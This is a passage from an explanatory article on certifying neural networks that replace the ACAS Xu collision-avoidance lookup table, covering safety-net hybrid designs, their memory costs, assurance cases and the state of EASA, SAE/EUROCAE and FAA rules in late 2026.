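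The program itself is ordinary software, which DO-178C handles well. Pagetti locates the gap in the learning phase, which existing standards do not address. Errors can enter in that phase even when the code that runs the networks is correct, as happened when the training loss weakened the online costs in the early ACAS Xu networks.

SAE International, which writes aerospace standards, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on this problem in 2019. The committee's first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), outlines what a new standard would need to contain.

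### A task with a complete specification

Most learning tasks are also hard to specify completely, a difficulty that *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls "specifiability" and lists among seven main challenges. The white paper came from the certification group of the DEEL research project, to which Pagetti belongs. Another of the group's case studies was a network that recognises railway signals in camera images. Nobody can list every possible image with the correct answer, so engineers must rely on labelled examples and argue that these represent what a train will encounter.

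Any statistical guarantee for such a network is an average, which may be taken over all possible training sets and future images, or over all future images for one trained network. Pagetti describes a guarantee for one network and one particular image as the ideal, but this would require knowing the distribution of the inputs.

ACAS Xu avoids this problem because the table gives the correct advisory at every grid point. Pagetti calls this the "simplest situation", in which the network replaces something already known. Overfitting usually makes a network worse on new cases, but it is desirable here because the ideal network would memorise the whole table.

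The table specifies only the output, however, and not the designers' real goal of few collisions and few unnecessary alerts.

### The hybrid design

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used this specification to design a controller that combines networks with part of the original table. They built it in four steps:

1. Divide the input range into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table.
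2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network might give anywhere in the box.
4. If the network might give an advisory that is not on the list, store the box and its table entries in a "safety net".

In flight, a check module determines whether the current situation falls in one of the stored boxes. If so, the controller uses the table entry, and otherwise it uses the network. Even a poor network is acceptable under this scheme, because its errors only make the safety net larger.

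The condition in step 4 is exact for boxes whose corners all have the same advisory, which are about 87% of the total. If that advisory is "strong left", the network must output "strong left" throughout the box. In the other boxes, the network may output any of the corner advisories at any point. For example, if one corner has "strong left" and another has "strong right", the network can switch between them inside the box without failing the check. The guarantee is therefore loosest at the boundaries between advisories, which were also the hardest places for closed-loop analyses.

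Damour and colleagues tested the design on a small part of the problem. They fixed the own aircraft's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and considered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation (τ = 0). This gave 304,000 boxes. The fast verifier, DeepPoly, took about 15 minutes, and the exact solvers then needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it could not decide.

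Covering all speeds would require about 36.8 million boxes, or 121 times as many. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need eight to ten months, and probably longer because each box would have five dimensions instead of three. This would take a lot of computing, but it is possible because many computers could share the work.

The researchers justified the fixed speeds by saying that they are usually the worst case, since slower aircraft receive similar advisories. This is not a safe reason to leave out other speeds, because the collisions in Bak and Tran's random simulations involved, on average, a much slower own aircraft and a much faster intruder than this test did.

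### Building the assurance case

An assurance case sets out a safety argument so that reviewers can challenge each step. It divides a main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and states the reasoning that connects them. It can also record "defeaters", circumstances in which the conclusion might not hold. Damour and colleagues built a case with about 120 elements. A simplified version of its central argument follows, with possible defeaters that earlier results suggest.

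| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The table states what the controller should do | Industry standard for ACAS Xu | The table itself gives a bad sequence of advisories |
| The safety net contains every box where the network could give a wrong advisory | Results from the verifiers | A bug or rounding error in a verifier |
| The controller switches to the safety net when it should | Conventional software tests | A coding error in the check module |
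| The hybrid behaves like the table during whole encounters | Simulations of both | A rare encounter outside the simulations |

Damour and colleagues included simulations because they doubted that matching a standardized table would be enough. They expected regulators to want further assurance because networks are opaque.

Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, extended the argument by connecting each piece of evidence to an objective in the standard that the SAE and EUROCAE committee was drafting. Their argument depends mainly on treating the table as the formal specification. Checking the network against the whole table then counts as testing it against every requirement, and the safety net corrects any remaining disagreements.

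Several of the researchers belonged to the committee, but they described their paper as a free interpretation of an unfinished draft, parts of which might have to change. The paper shows how an applicant could argue for certifying such a system, but no regulator has ruled on whether the argument is sufficient.

### Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS

Neither team released enough detail for others to reproduce the design. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published the first open-source version, for the simplified systems HCAS and VCAS. They call it a Safety Net.

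They trained each network only to choose the right advisory, not to reproduce the scores. Then they ran it on every grid point and stored each error, with the correct answer, in a small table. They compared networks of different shapes, training each one five times, and found that three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. The results for the final versions were:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
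|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On the ordinary processor of a powerful workstation, a decision took about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS. The system has to make only one decision per second, so the margin is large enough for much slower avionics.

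The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. When Christensen and colleagues compared network shapes, the median share of errors was ten to a hundred times lower for VCAS than for HCAS, but in the final versions the average share is more than six times higher for VCAS. One or two badly trained VCAS networks could explain this by raising the average across the nine networks without moving the median.

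### Whether the Safety Nets save memory

Christensen and colleagues compare both systems with the 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) needed to embed the ACAS Xu tables. On that basis, the HCAS Safety Net is about 860 times smaller and the VCAS one about 18 times smaller. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS Xu, and their Safety Nets return only an advisory, without its scores. A plain table that does the same needs one byte per grid point:

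HCAS: 40 × 53,792 = 2,151,680 bytes, or 2.05 MiB

VCAS: 9 × 4,053,465 = 36,481,185 bytes, or 34.8 MiB

For these two systems, compression therefore made the data larger. The HCAS Safety Net is 2.3 times as large as a plain table with the same answers, and the VCAS Safety Net is 6.4 times as large.

The HCAS networks alone take more space than the plain table. Each network replaces 53,792 one-byte entries with 21,105 four-byte parameters, which occupy 84,420 bytes. For VCAS, the corrections make the total larger than the plain table. Each correction takes about 280 bytes because the program stores the point's coordinates and other search data along with the advisory. A plain table doesn't need coordinates, since an entry's position in the file identifies the situation. With 2.23% of the points in the correction table, the corrections average 0.0223 × 280, or about 6.2 bytes for every point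 in the grid.

Christensen and colleagues note that a more compact format would need 17 bytes per VCAS correction and estimate that the whole Safety Net would then take about 20 MiB. That is less than the 34.8 MiB of a plain table, but the table would shrink to 17.4 MiB if each advisory were stored in half a byte, which is enough to distinguish all nine.

The comparison could come out differently at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the complete ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the table, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. At one byte per point, each part would take 1.2 GB. If a network still got 99.65% of the points right, it would need 4.2 million corrections. At 21 bytes each, enough for five coordinates and an advisory, the corrections would take only 88 MB.

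Nobody has shown that a reasonably small network can be that accurate on the full problem. HCAS fixes both speeds, stops at 56,000 feet although the standard requires about 85,000, and reduces the previous advisory to a single number. VCAS covers vertical speeds up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 in the standard. Christensen and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of the method. They warn that a production version would be considerably larger and that the sizes they report are not an estimate for certified ACAS X.

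Leaving out the scores also makes the task easier. A Safety Net for the full ACAS Xu would have to reproduce them because the system uses them in flight. A network rarely reproduces a score exactly, so the designers would have to decide how large an error counts as a mismatch.

### What agreement with the table guarantees

Christensen and colleagues checked only the grid points, not the whole boxes that Damour and colleagues checked. In operation, the newer system rounds every situation to the nearest grid point before it uses the network or the corrections, so the network receives only inputs that have been checked. Bak and Tran rounded inputs for a similar reason.

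Rounding makes the advisories cruder. The directions in HCAS are 9 degrees apart, so the system can misplace an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 13,000 feet, that is about 1,000 feet to one side, or twice the horizontal limit of an NMAC. Christensen and colleagues say that the original table-based systems interpolate between grid points, and they describe rounding as a deliberate departure. Between grid points, their system can therefore give a different advisory from an interpolated table, even though the two match at every grid point. They leave a guarantee for the regions between points to future work.

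Even with perfect agreement, an applicant needs separate evidence that the table itself prevents collisions. For the standardized ACAS Xu, some of that evidence would come from the work behind the industry specification. That evidence covers the complete system, including sensor errors, online costs and coordination, so it may no longer apply if a manufacturer changes how the system reads the table, by rounding or by discarding the scores. HCAS and VCAS are research systems, so they have no approved table for a Safety Net to match.

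### Matching the evidence to EASA's objectives

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning extends the usual development process with steps for preparing data, training a model and verifying what it learned. Christensen and colleagues compared Safety Nets with 11 of the concept paper's objectives.

One objective calls for a limit on how much worse a network might perform on new inputs than on its training data. Limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that the difference is exactly zero for a Safety Net. This is correct, but only because rounding leaves no new inputs. The network compresses known answers and never has to generalise, so the argument would not apply to the railway signals.

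Another objective is to test against the requirements. If the table is the requirement, running the network on every grid point is about as strong a test as possible.

The argument is weaker for stability, the requirement that small changes in the input should not cause erratic outputs. Christensen and colleagues say that the full check covers this too, because it includes every edge case. The check does show that the Safety Net changes its advisory exactly where the table does, but not that those changes, such as a jump from a left turn to a right turn between neighbouring points, are harmless.

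The June 2026 revision of the concept paper splits the objective on new inputs into an advance estimate and a later check. Christensen and colleagues say that Safety Nets satisfy the later check, but they concede that statistical theory is still too loose to provide the advance estimate for large networks. This is their reading of the objectives, not a decision by EASA.

### The rules in late 2026

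None of the documents specific to machine learning is yet a finished, binding rule for certifying a learned system on an aircraft.

| Body | Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| EASA | Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026; consultation closed on 12 August |
| EASA | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, published on 10 November 2025 |
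| SAE and EUROCAE | ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| FAA | *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* | Published in 2024, without a timetable |

EASA wrote Issue 2 for machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or cooperates with them (Level 2). The proposed Issue 3 adds Level 3, for systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). A network that advises a remote pilot would presumably belong to Level 1. An unmanned aircraft that flies its own avoidance manoeuvres could belong to Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely a person supervises it.

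The concept papers are a step towards rules. EASA (2026) describes NPA 2025-07 as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported that a second proposal would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation in 2026. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) still described the agency as moving towards such requirements.

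The SAE and EUROCAE document, which earlier papers call AS6983, is the closest thing machine learning has to DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of the end of December, with worked use cases to follow in June 2027.

The first edition of the standard for learned systems will cover only networks that learn from examples with known answers and stop learning before they enter service. A network trained to copy the ACAS Xu table meets both conditions. But SAE International and EUROCAE also limit the edition to level C, and manufacturers cannot use it if their hazard assessment requires a higher level. An incorrect advisory could steer an aircraft into a collision, so a regulator might well require level A or B, which would put the network outside the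 edition's scope.

Safety Nets may offer a way around this problem. If the manufacturer has tested a network on every input it can receive, it could argue that the training no longer matters and that the network is only a way to store the table. A regulator would still have to accept that argument. For a system as small as HCAS or VCAS, it would be simpler to install the table itself.

The FAA is less specific than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* identifies systems that learn their behaviour as a new challenge, and *Technical Discipline*, a page on the agency's machine learning work, says that traditional design assurance cannot guarantee the safety of these systems. EASA's roadmap expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, but the FAA's gives no dates (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). The FAA calls its roadmap a living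 document but has apparently not published a successor. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report for the agency, names collision avoidance as a promising use and says it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

No regulator appears to have certified a collision avoidance system whose alerting logic is a neural network. The approvals of ACAS Xa set no precedent for certifying one, because ACAS Xa uses the lookup table itself.
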